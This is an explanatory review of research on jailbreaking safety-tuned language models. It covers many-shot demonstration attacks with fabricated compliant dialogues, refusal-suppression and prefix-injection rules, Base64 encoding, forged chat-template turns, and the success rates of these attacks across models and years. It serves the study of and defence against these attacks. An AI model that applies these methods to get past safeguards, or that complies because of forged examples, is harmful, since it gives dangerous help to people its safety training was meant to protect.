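# In-context demonstration attacks on safety-tuned language models and their mechanisms

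## What are demonstration attacks, and what do they act on?

A demonstration attack is a kind of jailbreak, an input that makes a safety-tuned language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker writes a series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions without objecting, adds the real request at the end, and sends the whole text to the model. The text contains no instruction to drop the model's rules. With tens to hundreds of examples, the attack is usually called many-shot jailbreaking, after the 2024 conference paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues.

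Refusal suppression, an older and more direct jailbreak, instructs the model to avoid the words and forms in which it usually refuses. It and demonstration attacks can produce the same harmful answer, but it is much less clear whether they work through the same mechanism. Understanding that question requires some idea of what a refusal is and how a model processes a conversation.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

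A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text.

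Pretraining teaches a model to continue documents, and nothing in it rewards helpful answers. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large, purely pretrained model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a convention on plant varieties.

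Developers then add further rounds of training. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good replies, so that it learns to answer. Preference tuning shifts its replies towards those people rate more highly. Safety tuning applies the same methods to harmful requests, with a refusal as the desired reply. This later training usually corrects only the assistant's side of the conversation, as G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction*.

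A refusal is therefore still a continuation of text. After a harmful request, the tuned model gives high probability to the opening words of an apology. Companies often put separate filters around a model to check its inputs and outputs, but the model's own refusal depends on next-token probabilities. Both jailbreaks exploit the fact that these probabilities depend on everything in the prompt.

### One stream of tokens

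A chat template is a set of formatting rules that converts the separate messages users see in a chat product into the single sequence of tokens the model receives. For each message, the template writes an opening marker, the name of the role (user, assistant or tool), the text and a closing marker, in that order. After the last message, it opens a new assistant turn, which the model continues.

Most current templates use special tokens as markers. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a user who types a marker's characters into a message produces several ordinary tokens, never the special one. This precaution stops attackers from forging turns by typing markers, but it does not help if they can submit a whole conversation history, because the template itself then wraps the invented assistant turns in genuine markers. The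 model receives the same tokens it would have if it had written those turns, so only their wording could reveal the forgery.

If the attacker instead pastes a transcript into one user message, its role markers are imitations. A model could detect the forgery by looking back to the most recent special token and reading the role named after it. A two-layer network could do this, as Edelman and colleagues point out, but real models don't do so reliably. In one of their tests, an AI agent read a document or email in which the researchers had planted a fake user message with imitation markers. The agent carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). Follow-up tests showed that the models relied on both writing style and anything that looked like a marker. The test forged a user message, whereas a demonstration attack forges assistant messages,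 so the result carries over only by analogy, but it exposes a general weakness in how models keep track of who wrote what.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice forged assistant text. They asked models harmless either-or questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text in the assistant's name that argued for the other option, and asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their form, and had no false positives. Four of the eight models detected almost none. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, models that were only asked to continue almost never mentioned that a turn had been replaced.

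There is some evidence, however, that larger tuned models can at least partly distinguish their own turns from invented ones. G. and Lindsey found that each of five tuned models spread its probabilities less widely over possible next tokens when reading its own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same questions. Pretrained models without the later tuning showed no such gap, and neither did tuned models of about two billion parameters. A few of the larger tuned models can report whether they wrote a turn when asked, but they seldom bring it up unprompted.

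### Learning from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains three invented exchanges in which a user asks how long to boil an egg, why the sea is salty and when swallows fly south, and the assistant answers each question in a rhyming couplet. The prompt ends with a new question about how a bicycle stays upright. A capable model will very probably answer in verse, even though the prompt contains no request for rhyme and the model's weights haven't changed. If the same model receives only the bicycle question, it answers in prose.

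In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the prompt as the list x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_new. Each x is an input, each y is the corresponding output, and the model has to supply the output for x_new. Each input-output pair is called a demonstration, or shot.

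The technique has many legitimate uses. For example, a model shown a few film reviews with their ratings can rate the next one. Those examples teach one narrow task. Wei and colleagues stress that the examples in an attack have a broader effect, because they come from many subjects, possibly unrelated to the final request, and all show the assistant willing to answer. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language summary of the work by Anil and colleagues, accordingly describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. On that view, the model picks up compliance the same way it picked up the rhyme, even though it has been trained to refuse harmful requests.

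### The same request in three prompts

The table sets the two attacks beside an ordinary request. Square brackets stand for text that it leaves out.

| Prompt | Contents, in order | What the prompt states about refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | [harmful request] | Nothing |
| Refusal suppression | [harmful request] [rules against refusing] | Forbids its usual forms |
| Demonstration attack | [question 1] [compliant answer 1] … [question n] [compliant answer n] [harmful request] | Nothing |

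*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025), a study of many-shot jailbreaking, calls refusal suppression explicit and the fabricated dialogue implicit. Refusal suppression is explicit because the prompt contains a command that rules out refusal. Removing that command leaves only the request.

In a demonstration attack there is no such sentence to underline. Every line belongs either to an invented exchange or to the final request, and none of them is about how the model should reply. If the model treats compliance as expected, it has inferred this from the run of examples. (An attacker can also write commands into the invented user's lines. The result is a hybrid, and its success reveals little about what examples do by themselves.)

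These labels describe the text of the prompt. Ma and colleagues go further and argue that the fabricated dialogue has a similar effect to the explicit rules, because both push the model to follow instructions at the expense of safety, an idea known as competing objectives. The wording of a prompt can't establish this causal claim. A model might comply after a hundred compliant answers because it has inferred an unstated instruction, or because another compliant answer is the most likely continuation of the text.

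### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs only a way to put the invented turns in the model's prompt, not access to its weights. Anil and colleagues note that the plain form of their attack requires an API, which lets programs send requests to a model, because consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not let users insert an invented history.

APIs commonly accept such a history. Most providers keep no record of the conversation on their servers and rely on the caller to send all of it with every request, according to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025). In Anthropic's current documentation, *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers may write their own. Anthropic's models after the Claude 4.5 generation do reject a prefill, in which the caller writes the opening of the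 reply that the model is about to give. A demonstration attack doesn't need a prefill, because its invented turns all come before that reply.

Microsoft suggests that commercial services either store the history on the server or sign it cryptographically so that changes can be detected. Neither helps much when people run a model on their own machines, because they control the whole input.

An attacker can paste a transcript into a single message without any special interface. The speaker labels are then ordinary text, but the attack may not depend on genuine labels, because it still worked when Anil and colleagues replaced the user and assistant labels with "Question" and "Answer". Length was the tighter limit at the start of 2023, when a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay. The longest attacks in the 2024 paper ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

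### How to count a success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. This rate can change severalfold depending on how a person or an automated judge decides what counts as complying.

Refusal-phrase matching is the scoring method that takes the least compute. A program searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, since an answer can contain none of these phrases and still be useless to the person asking. The main alternative is a judge, a second model that reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful.

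Ma and colleagues scored the same attacks with both methods, and in one case the success rates differed widely. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on the 520 harmful instructions in the AdvBench test set, with 32 invented exchanges before each request. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 45.96%, while the judge, Meta's Llama-Guard-3, gave 8.85%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model often produced harmless text loosely related to the request, with no refusal phrase in it.

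The two measures disagree even on whether adding examples strengthens the attack. Between 32 and 128 examples, the phrase-matching rate fell to 34.61% while the judge's rate rose to 10.96%. With no examples at all, phrase matching counted 16.35% of requests as successes, against 0.38% for the judge. On GLM-4-9B, another small open model, the judge's rate was higher. With 32 examples it was 32.11%, against 23.27% by phrase matching, which is what one would expect from a model that apologises and then complies. All of these figures somewhat favour the attacker, because Ma and colleagues tried each request three times and counted a success if any attempt worked.

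Judges are better than phrase lists, but they vary a great deal. Mu compared six automated evaluators with human labels on 400 answers. The best agreed with people 92.3% of the time, and the widely used HarmBench classifier 88.3%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports worse results for general chat models used as judges. On 596 answers with human labels, three such models found between 6% and 65% of those that people had marked as harmful. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of models. In a case that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) takes from earlier work, a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

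A third measure does without a verdict on the model's answers. The researcher fixes a compliant answer in advance and computes how probable the model makes it. Anil and colleagues use the negative log-probability

−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

where the q's and a's are the invented questions and answers, q\* is the final request and a\* is the compliant answer to it. They average this over many requests and many draws of examples. Lower values mean that compliance is more likely. The advantage is sensitivity. If added examples raise the probability of a compliant answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who samples a hundred answers will almost certainly see no success in either case, yet the measure drops from 13.8 to 9.2. The drawbacks are that it tracks particular wordings, when a model could comply in many others, and that some providers do not release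 the probabilities.

The choice of measure matters especially when comparing the two attacks. Refusal suppression forbids the phrases that a phrase matcher looks for, so the matcher counts a useless answer as a success if it follows the rules. Judges may have a milder form of the same problem. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that adding a single sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer flipped the chat-model judges' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. An attack that removes such sentences could therefore score higher than a demonstration attack even when the harmful content is the same.

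## How do refusal-suppression instructions work?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced refusal suppression as an attack and gave the explanation that researchers still cite. The rules in its prompt forbid apologies, disclaimers and similar language, but none of the rules requires harmful content. A model could in principle follow them all and still decline in unusual wording, but the leading models of 2023 sometimes answered the request instead.

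### Training goals in conflict

A safety-tuned model has learned to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most prompts don't bring these goals into conflict. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt use the term "competing objectives" for cases where a prompt does. The model's output must then be either behaviour that safety training was meant to prevent or a reply that its other training heavily penalises.

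Refusal-suppression instructions forbid the model's usual apology, which creates a conflict between instruction-following and safety training at the very start of the reply. Instruction-following training makes the apology less likely and openings that lead into an answer more likely. Once the model has produced the first words of an answer, it tends to continue, because documents in its pretraining data that begin explaining something usually go on explaining it and rarely reverse abruptly.

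The probability of a full harmful answer is roughly the product of two numbers:

P(reply opens as an answer) × P(reply continues | it opened as an answer)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model given a bare request has a 1% chance of starting its reply compliantly and, if it does, a 95% chance of continuing to comply. It then complies just under 1% of the time. If the rules raise the first probability to 40% and leave the second unchanged, it complies 38% of the time. On this account, the rules can work without changing the model's assessment of the request, as long as they change the first few words of its reply.

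Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt doubt that larger models will escape the problem, because they trace it to what developers train models to do. They point to InstructGPT, the OpenAI method on which GPT-4 builds. Its training maximises, in simplified form,

reward − β · (divergence from the earlier model) + γ · (log-probability of pretraining text)

The reward represents human preferences about replies, which can include a preference for refusals. The terms weighted by β and γ keep the model close to its previous behaviour and to ordinary text. So even training that teaches a model to refuse trades refusals off against text prediction.

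### Prefix injection and mismatched generalisation

Prefix injection exploits the same conflict, but it dictates an opening that makes refusal unlikely instead of ruling out the openings that lead to one. The attacker tells the model to begin with a harmless-looking sentence of cheerful agreement. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the sentence. It is then unlikely to refuse, because in pretraining text a refusal hardly ever follows such a start. (The model writes the opening itself, so this is not a prefill.) Prefix injection relies more on pretraining, whereas refusal suppression relies mainly on instruction following.

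Restricting the model's writing style can have a similar effect without mentioning refusal. One of the 2023 prompts limited the model to simple vocabulary, which made its usual polished refusal hard to write. This prompt succeeded about as often as refusal suppression.

*Jailbroken* also describes a separate weakness, mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand inputs on which it never learned to refuse. The paper's main example is Base64, a scheme that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it was capable enough to read requests in that form, and it answered 34% of them in the strongest version of the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, mostly failed to understand them, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer.

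Under competing objectives, safety training applies to the prompt but other training outweighs it, whereas under mismatched generalisation the prompt is too unfamiliar for safety training to apply. The difference also matters for demonstration attacks, because a prompt containing a hundred invented exchanges might work through either mechanism or both.

### The 2023 experiment and its controls

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested 30 attacks, one of which used a few examples, against 32 harmful requests. They took all 16 harmful examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report and adapted the other 16 from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The developers had therefore already had a chance to train against such requests. The attacker could send chat messages but could not change the system prompt or the conversation history, and so could not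 forge assistant turns.

The researchers sampled at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. They labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and counted any on-topic answer as a success, however poor its quality.

The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered. The results are historical, since the models were released in March and April 2023.

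| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Same instruction, neutral greeting as prefix | 6% | 0% |

In the most informative control, the researchers inverted the rules, so that the prompt invited the model to apologise, for example. The prompt still included a list of instructions about how to reply, but the model no longer complied with the request, so the presence of rules alone can't explain the attack's success. Similarly, the neutral greeting used to test prefix injection shows that telling a model to start with particular words does little unless those words make a refusal unlikely.

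These percentages come from small counts. On GPT-4, refusal suppression worked on eight requests and its inverted version on none. On Claude, the counts were five and none. On GPT-4, prefix injection worked on seven requests and its inverted version on two.

The inverted list also pushes the model towards refusing, so it isn't a neutral control. A list of equally demanding rules on an unrelated matter would have helped show whether any long set of instructions weakens refusals somewhat. There is reason to suspect it might, because in the same study, prompts that combined many unrelated requests succeeded on 44% of the harmful requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude. The researchers attributed this to mismatched generalisation.

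A more basic limit is that the models were closed, so Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt saw only the replies. They explain the effect through token probabilities, which they didn't measure, and describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation". The rules might instead hint that the user wants an unrestricted assistant, and that hint might change how the model treats the whole request. This would also produce 25% with the rules and 0% with their opposites. To separate the two accounts, a researcher could fix the first words of a harmful answer and check whether the rules still make the rest more probable. If the rules affect only the opening, they should make little difference after it.

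### Does it still work?

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) reran the 2023 templates on a range of models, with reasoning turned off in models that had it. They tried each of 100 harmful requests five times at temperature 1 and counted a success if the HarmBench classifier labeled any of the five replies harmful. They also tried each plain request five times.

| Model | Plain request | Refusal suppression | Prefix injection |
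|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 58% | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 19% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 38% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 8% | 4% |

Prefix injection no longer helps on the three newest models here, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but refusal suppression still had a large effect on two of them. If both attacks exploit the same conflict, developers have evidently had more success against prefix injection than against refusal suppression. It isn't clear from the rates whether the newer models declined to write the agreeable opening or wrote it and then refused. The second possibility would mean that training had weakened the tendency to continue an answer once begun.

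GPT-4's 25% and GPT-4o's 38% don't show a rise, because the requests, the judges and the number of tries all differ. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the effect of repeated tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. They also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, with no jailbreak, and their stricter judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests.

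Refusal suppression succeeded against GPT-4o on an average of 28% of tries. By the same formula, five tries would have broken about 81% of requests if all were equally vulnerable, but the actual figure was 38%. So the rules worked on most tries for a minority of requests and failed on all five tries for the rest. The wording of refusals alone doesn't explain why some requests were so much more vulnerable than others, unless the model's preference for refusing those requests was weaker to begin with.

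Luo and Han report results for refusal suppression on newer models, but without a plain-request baseline. On 200 requests from another test set, it succeeded 5% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 66.5% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both small models from 2026. They left out the strongest proprietary models because attack success rates were close to zero in pilot runs, which they attribute to the providers' extensive internal safety mechanisms. Those mechanisms may include filters around the model, so the near-zero rates don't measure the model's own refusals alone.

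*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) covers more models, but it combines refusal suppression with a role for the model to play. The paper is mainly about jailbreaks hidden in comic strips, and it tests this combined text prompt as a comparison, using 200 harmful requests on 20 models. The prompt raised the attack success rate from 19% to 95.5% on Gemma 3 27B, from 14.5% to 86% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 10.5% to 81% on Llama 4 Maverick. The increase was much smaller on OpenAI's models, from 4.5% to 7.5% on GPT-5 and from 6.5% to 12.5% on GPT-5.1.

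The attack backfired on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which complied with 29% of harmful requests without the rules and 21% with them. The rules also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 25%. Tan and colleagues found a rise in these refusals on GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5 9B too, where the rules didn't help the attacker either. These models may have learned to treat such rules as a warning sign. Older models show the reverse. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, for example, refused 34% of harmless requests without the rules and none with them. Part of that drop could be an artefact of the phrase matching used to count refusals, but this can't explain the increases in the other models.

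These results count against the strongest reading of *Jailbroken*, that the conflict is built into how developers train models and this attack should therefore persist. They don't rule out a weaker reading, because the 2023 template has been public for years and developers could have trained against it specifically. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt saw something similar at the time. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, and even a harmless request in the same format, but other attacks still worked on it. Low success rates for a well-known set of rules show that developers can block one kind of attack. These measurements don't show whether newly written rules would work better on the same models.

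### What reasoning models do with the rules

Reasoning models write a chain of intermediate text, called a trace, before they reply. This complicates the 2023 account, in which the outcome depends entirely on the first words after the prompt. A trace puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the rules and the reply, and the model can spell out the conflict there before it chooses how to begin its reply.

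Tan and colleagues read a small number of such traces from a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under the suppression rules, the model often spent much of the trace weighing the rules against safety. In one passage it noted that an ordinary refusal might break a rule about how to begin. Elsewhere it returned to its safety guidelines and called the request "a clear violation". In several traces it alternated between the two considerations, which the researchers compare to an infinite loop.

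This is the most direct sign so far that a model can explicitly represent the clash. Tan and colleagues suggest that the attack may exploit the deliberation itself, but they present the traces as illustrations from one model family and do not report how many there were. Their success rates give some reason for doubt. The traces presumably come from Qwen3.5 9B, the model in their main test, where the rules did no better than the plain request. The long arguments with the rules may simply be records of failed attacks.

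Models can also reconcile the two demands by changing how they word a refusal. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 mini replied to a request containing many rules by avoiding the first person and saying that the "request won't be fulfilled". The 2023 account doesn't allow for this outcome. It assumes that a model will answer when its usual refusals become improbable, but a model with enough other ways to refuse can still decline.

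However, reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model. The rules succeeded on 88% of requests with the standard version of Qwen3-VL 235B and on 74.5% with its reasoning version. Across the whole test, Tan and colleagues found that reasoning versions were not consistently safer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines how decisions to refuse or comply emerge within reasoning traces, but on requests without jailbreaks. It lists the effect of jailbreaks on reasoning models as an open question.

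## Can a fabricated dialogue weaken refusals without any instruction?

Refusal suppression depends on rules about how to reply, and in the 2023 experiment it stopped working when the researchers inverted those rules. A demonstration attack has no rules to invert, so since 2023 several groups have instead sent models the same harmful requests with and without a fabricated dialogue in front of them, changing nothing else. The examples alone weakened refusals in most of the models they tried, by between a few percentage points and almost 90.

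### The In-Context Attack

Wei and colleagues introduced a short version in October 2023 and called it the In-Context Attack. They picked 20 harmful requests at random from AdvBench and paired each with a compliant answer, which they obtained by attacking Vicuna 7B, a weakly defended open model. They placed between 1 and 20 of these pairs before each test request. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results.

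The targets were Vicuna itself, two other small open models and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On AdvBench, the researchers scored each answer with both a list of refusal phrases and the HarmBench classifier, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. This guards against the inflated scores that phrase matching alone gives.

The table shows the AdvBench results from the paper's 2024 revision. A dash means Wei and colleagues have no result. For the open models, this is because the examples didn't fit in the context window.

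| Examples | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

All four models refused nearly every request when shown no examples, so the examples account for almost all of the effect. GPT-4 seemed immune when shown five examples, but it complied with almost half of the requests when shown ten.

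The examples in this test came from the same collection as the requests, so some may have closely resembled the request that followed. Wei and colleagues also ran the attack on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, where such overlap is less of a concern. The success rate on GPT-4 rose from 11% with no examples to 65% with 20, and on Llama 2 from 3% to 50% with ten. The effect was smaller than in the earlier test but still large. The 65% rate on GPT-4 also exceeded the 43% that HarmBench's maintainers had measured for TAP, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.

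### From twenty examples to hundreds

The small open models in that experiment had context windows of only about 4,000 tokens, which limited how far Wei and colleagues could scale the attack. Anil and colleagues had access to models with much longer context windows and ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's main model in the second half of 2023. Their standard attack contained no instructions and presented its examples in random order.

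To compare prompts of different lengths fairly, the researchers built each long prompt once and cut examples from its beginning to make the shorter ones, so every version ended with the same question. Claude 2.0 also judged the answers. Given about a dozen labelled examples, it agreed with human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 answers.

The table gives the share of harmful answers from Claude 2.0 in four categories of request.

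| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. At 205 examples, the model still didn't give a harmful answer to about six in ten of the violent or hateful requests, so "consistently" can't mean that it always complied. Rates of harmful answers were still rising at the longest prompts the researchers tried.

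Claude 2.0 was far more resistant to short attacks than GPT-4. With 16 examples, it gave harmful answers to at most 6% of requests in any category, whereas GPT-4 complied with 79% of AdvBench requests after 15. The requests, examples and judges all differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two models. Anil and colleagues claim that the usual safety training is enough to stop the short version of the attack. This holds for their own results on Claude 2.0, but the GPT-4 result counts against it as a general claim, because GPT-4 had also been through safety training.

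The effect also depends on the behaviour that the examples demonstrate. In one test, the examples showed users asking harmless questions, such as how to buy a guitar or about Cantonese opera, and an assistant answering with abuse. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. Eight examples had almost no effect on its answers to harmful requests. A plausible reason is that safety training had concentrated on harmful requests, and the harmless questions contained nothing to refuse.

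Anil and colleagues' third test used yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits such as psychopathy. They ran it on five models from different developers: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. In the examples, the assistant always answered as a person with the trait would. Around 128 examples were enough to make all five models answer that way almost every time.

This is the broadest result in the paper, but it is weak evidence about refusals. The model only has to choose between two short answers, after seeing more than a hundred examples of which kind to choose. That is close to ordinary in-context learning, and a model could do it without becoming any more likely to explain how to commit a crime. The results on harmful requests are more direct evidence, but the paper gives detailed rates for them only for Claude 2.0.

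A separate part of the same team reran the attack on HarmBench with its own code. On Claude 2.0, the attack with 128 examples had a higher success rate than any other in the benchmark, including several that use automated search. The benchmark's human-written jailbreaks had not worked on Claude 2.0 at all. The use of separate code rules out a coding error as the explanation, but the original team was still checking its own finding.

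### Where more examples stop helping

Ma and colleagues independently tested the attack on five open models released between May and December 2024. They mainly studied a stronger version, but also ran the plain version as a baseline. The table shows the plain version's success rate on the 520 AdvBench requests, as judged by Llama-Guard-3. As before, a request counts as a success if any of three tries worked, each with a fresh draw of examples.

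| Model | 0 examples | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58% | 3.08% | 16.15% | 31.92% | 45.00% | 41.92% |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.35% | 34.23% | 34.04% | 32.11% | 36.15% | 32.88% |
| OpenChat 3.6 8B | 25.19% | 43.65% | 45.38% | 48.08% | 50.77% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.38% | 3.08% | 7.12% | 8.85% | 10.58% | 10.96% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.00% | 0.96% | 2.12% | 3.27% | – | – |

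Llama 3.1 provides some of the clearest evidence that the effect exists. Its weights are public, so the researchers could run it themselves, with no hidden filter between the prompt and the model. It complied with 3 of the 520 requests when given no examples and with 234 when given 64.

The five models are similar in size but differ greatly in how much the examples affect them. Eight examples raised GLM-4's rate from about 1% to 34%, and adding more made almost no difference. OLMo 2 reached only 3% with 32 examples, the most it could handle. That increase, from no requests to 17, is too large to put down to chance but would be of little use to an attacker.

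With no examples, all five models complied more often on HarmBench than on AdvBench, partly because a quarter of HarmBench's requests concern copyright and most models comply with those anyway. Llama 3.1's compliance rate on HarmBench rose from 26% with no examples to 43% with 64, an increase of 17 points, compared with 44 points on AdvBench. A HarmBench success rate is therefore weak evidence of the effect of examples unless the rate without examples is also reported.

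The levelling off conflicts with the steady rise Anil and colleagues found on Claude 2.0. Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. First, models with around eight billion parameters can accept long prompts but may not keep track of the contents as well as larger models. Second, the models came out after the attack became public, and some, such as Llama 3.1, had received safety training aimed at long prompts. If that training had concentrated on attacks with a particular number of examples, the success rate could rise up to a point and then fall.

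Poor long-context ability also fits Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer examples. But it can't explain why adding examples stopped having an effect on GLM-4 after only eight, when the prompt was still short. A simpler explanation is that the first few examples get GLM-4 to answer the requests it was only weakly inclined to refuse, and that this attack can't get it to answer the rest.

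The case for targeted safety training is stronger on Llama 3.1, though the evidence is indirect. The fall from 45% to 42% between 64 and 128 examples amounts to 16 requests, which could easily be chance. But the strengthened attack in the same paper fell from 74% to 58% over the same range, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama 3.1 therefore seems less vulnerable to very long versions of the attack, but it's unclear from the success rates whether this is due to its safety training or its difficulty with long prompts. Comparing it with Claude 2.0, which showed no levelling off, doesn't settle the matter either, because Claude 2.0 was larger and also predated the attack's publication.

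Ma and colleagues also measured how much of Llama 3.1's attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, goes to earlier examples as it reads each new one. That share stopped growing after about 24 examples. They suggest that this may explain the limited gains from longer prompts, but the timing matches poorly because the success rate rose another 13 points between 32 and 64 examples.

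In all of these experiments, adding examples also lengthens the prompt. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that length is the main factor, and that even random filler text can weaken refusals. If so, some of the effect in the tables above may come from the longer prompt rather than from the examples of an assistant complying.

### Does the attack still work in late 2026?

Before Anil and colleagues announced many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024, Anthropic had briefed other AI developers and put some mitigations in place on its own systems. Developers have since had more than two years to train against the attack or filter it out. For example, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that further training and cleaning up the input each made the attack somewhat less effective.

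*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) used the plain attack with 256 examples as a baseline for its own new jailbreak. The tests used 50 requests from AdvBench, scored by two different judges, and 80 from HarmBench. The average in the last column weights the two sets equally.

| Model | AdvBench, GPT-4 as judge | AdvBench, Llama Guard as judge | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
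| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 68% | 71% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 50% | 36% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack still succeeded on about two thirds of requests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, whose researchers had published the attack and warned competitors about it. It had little or no effect on the two OpenAI models and the two large Chinese ones. Neither size nor general capability explains this pattern, because the old seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was more vulnerable than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The differences more likely come from what each developer did about the attack.

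These figures come without plain-request rates for comparison, which matters more for some models than others. In the test by Luo and Han described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with only 5% of plain requests, even with five tries at each. If its successor is similar, the examples account for most of the 68.5%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, however, complied with 29% of plain requests in the study by Tan and colleagues, so a good part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44% may be requests it would have answered anyway.

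The conditions may also have differed across models. Every attack nominally used 256 examples, but the average number of tokens per attack ranged from about 32,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HarmBench to nearly 157,000 for Kimi K2.5 on AdvBench. These counts include the judge's tokens and any repeated tries, so they don't directly measure prompt length. Still, the fivefold spread is a reason not to read much into small differences between models.

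The Qwen result can be roughly checked against Ma and colleagues' earlier test of the same model. With 128 examples, they found rates of 8% on a 50-request subset of AdvBench and 49% on HarmBench. He and Li found 10% and 44% with 256 examples. The two groups worked separately and got nearly the same rates, and doubling the number of examples made little difference to this model. Ma and colleagues also measured 33% on HarmBench with no examples, so the attack raised the rate by far less than 44 percentage points.

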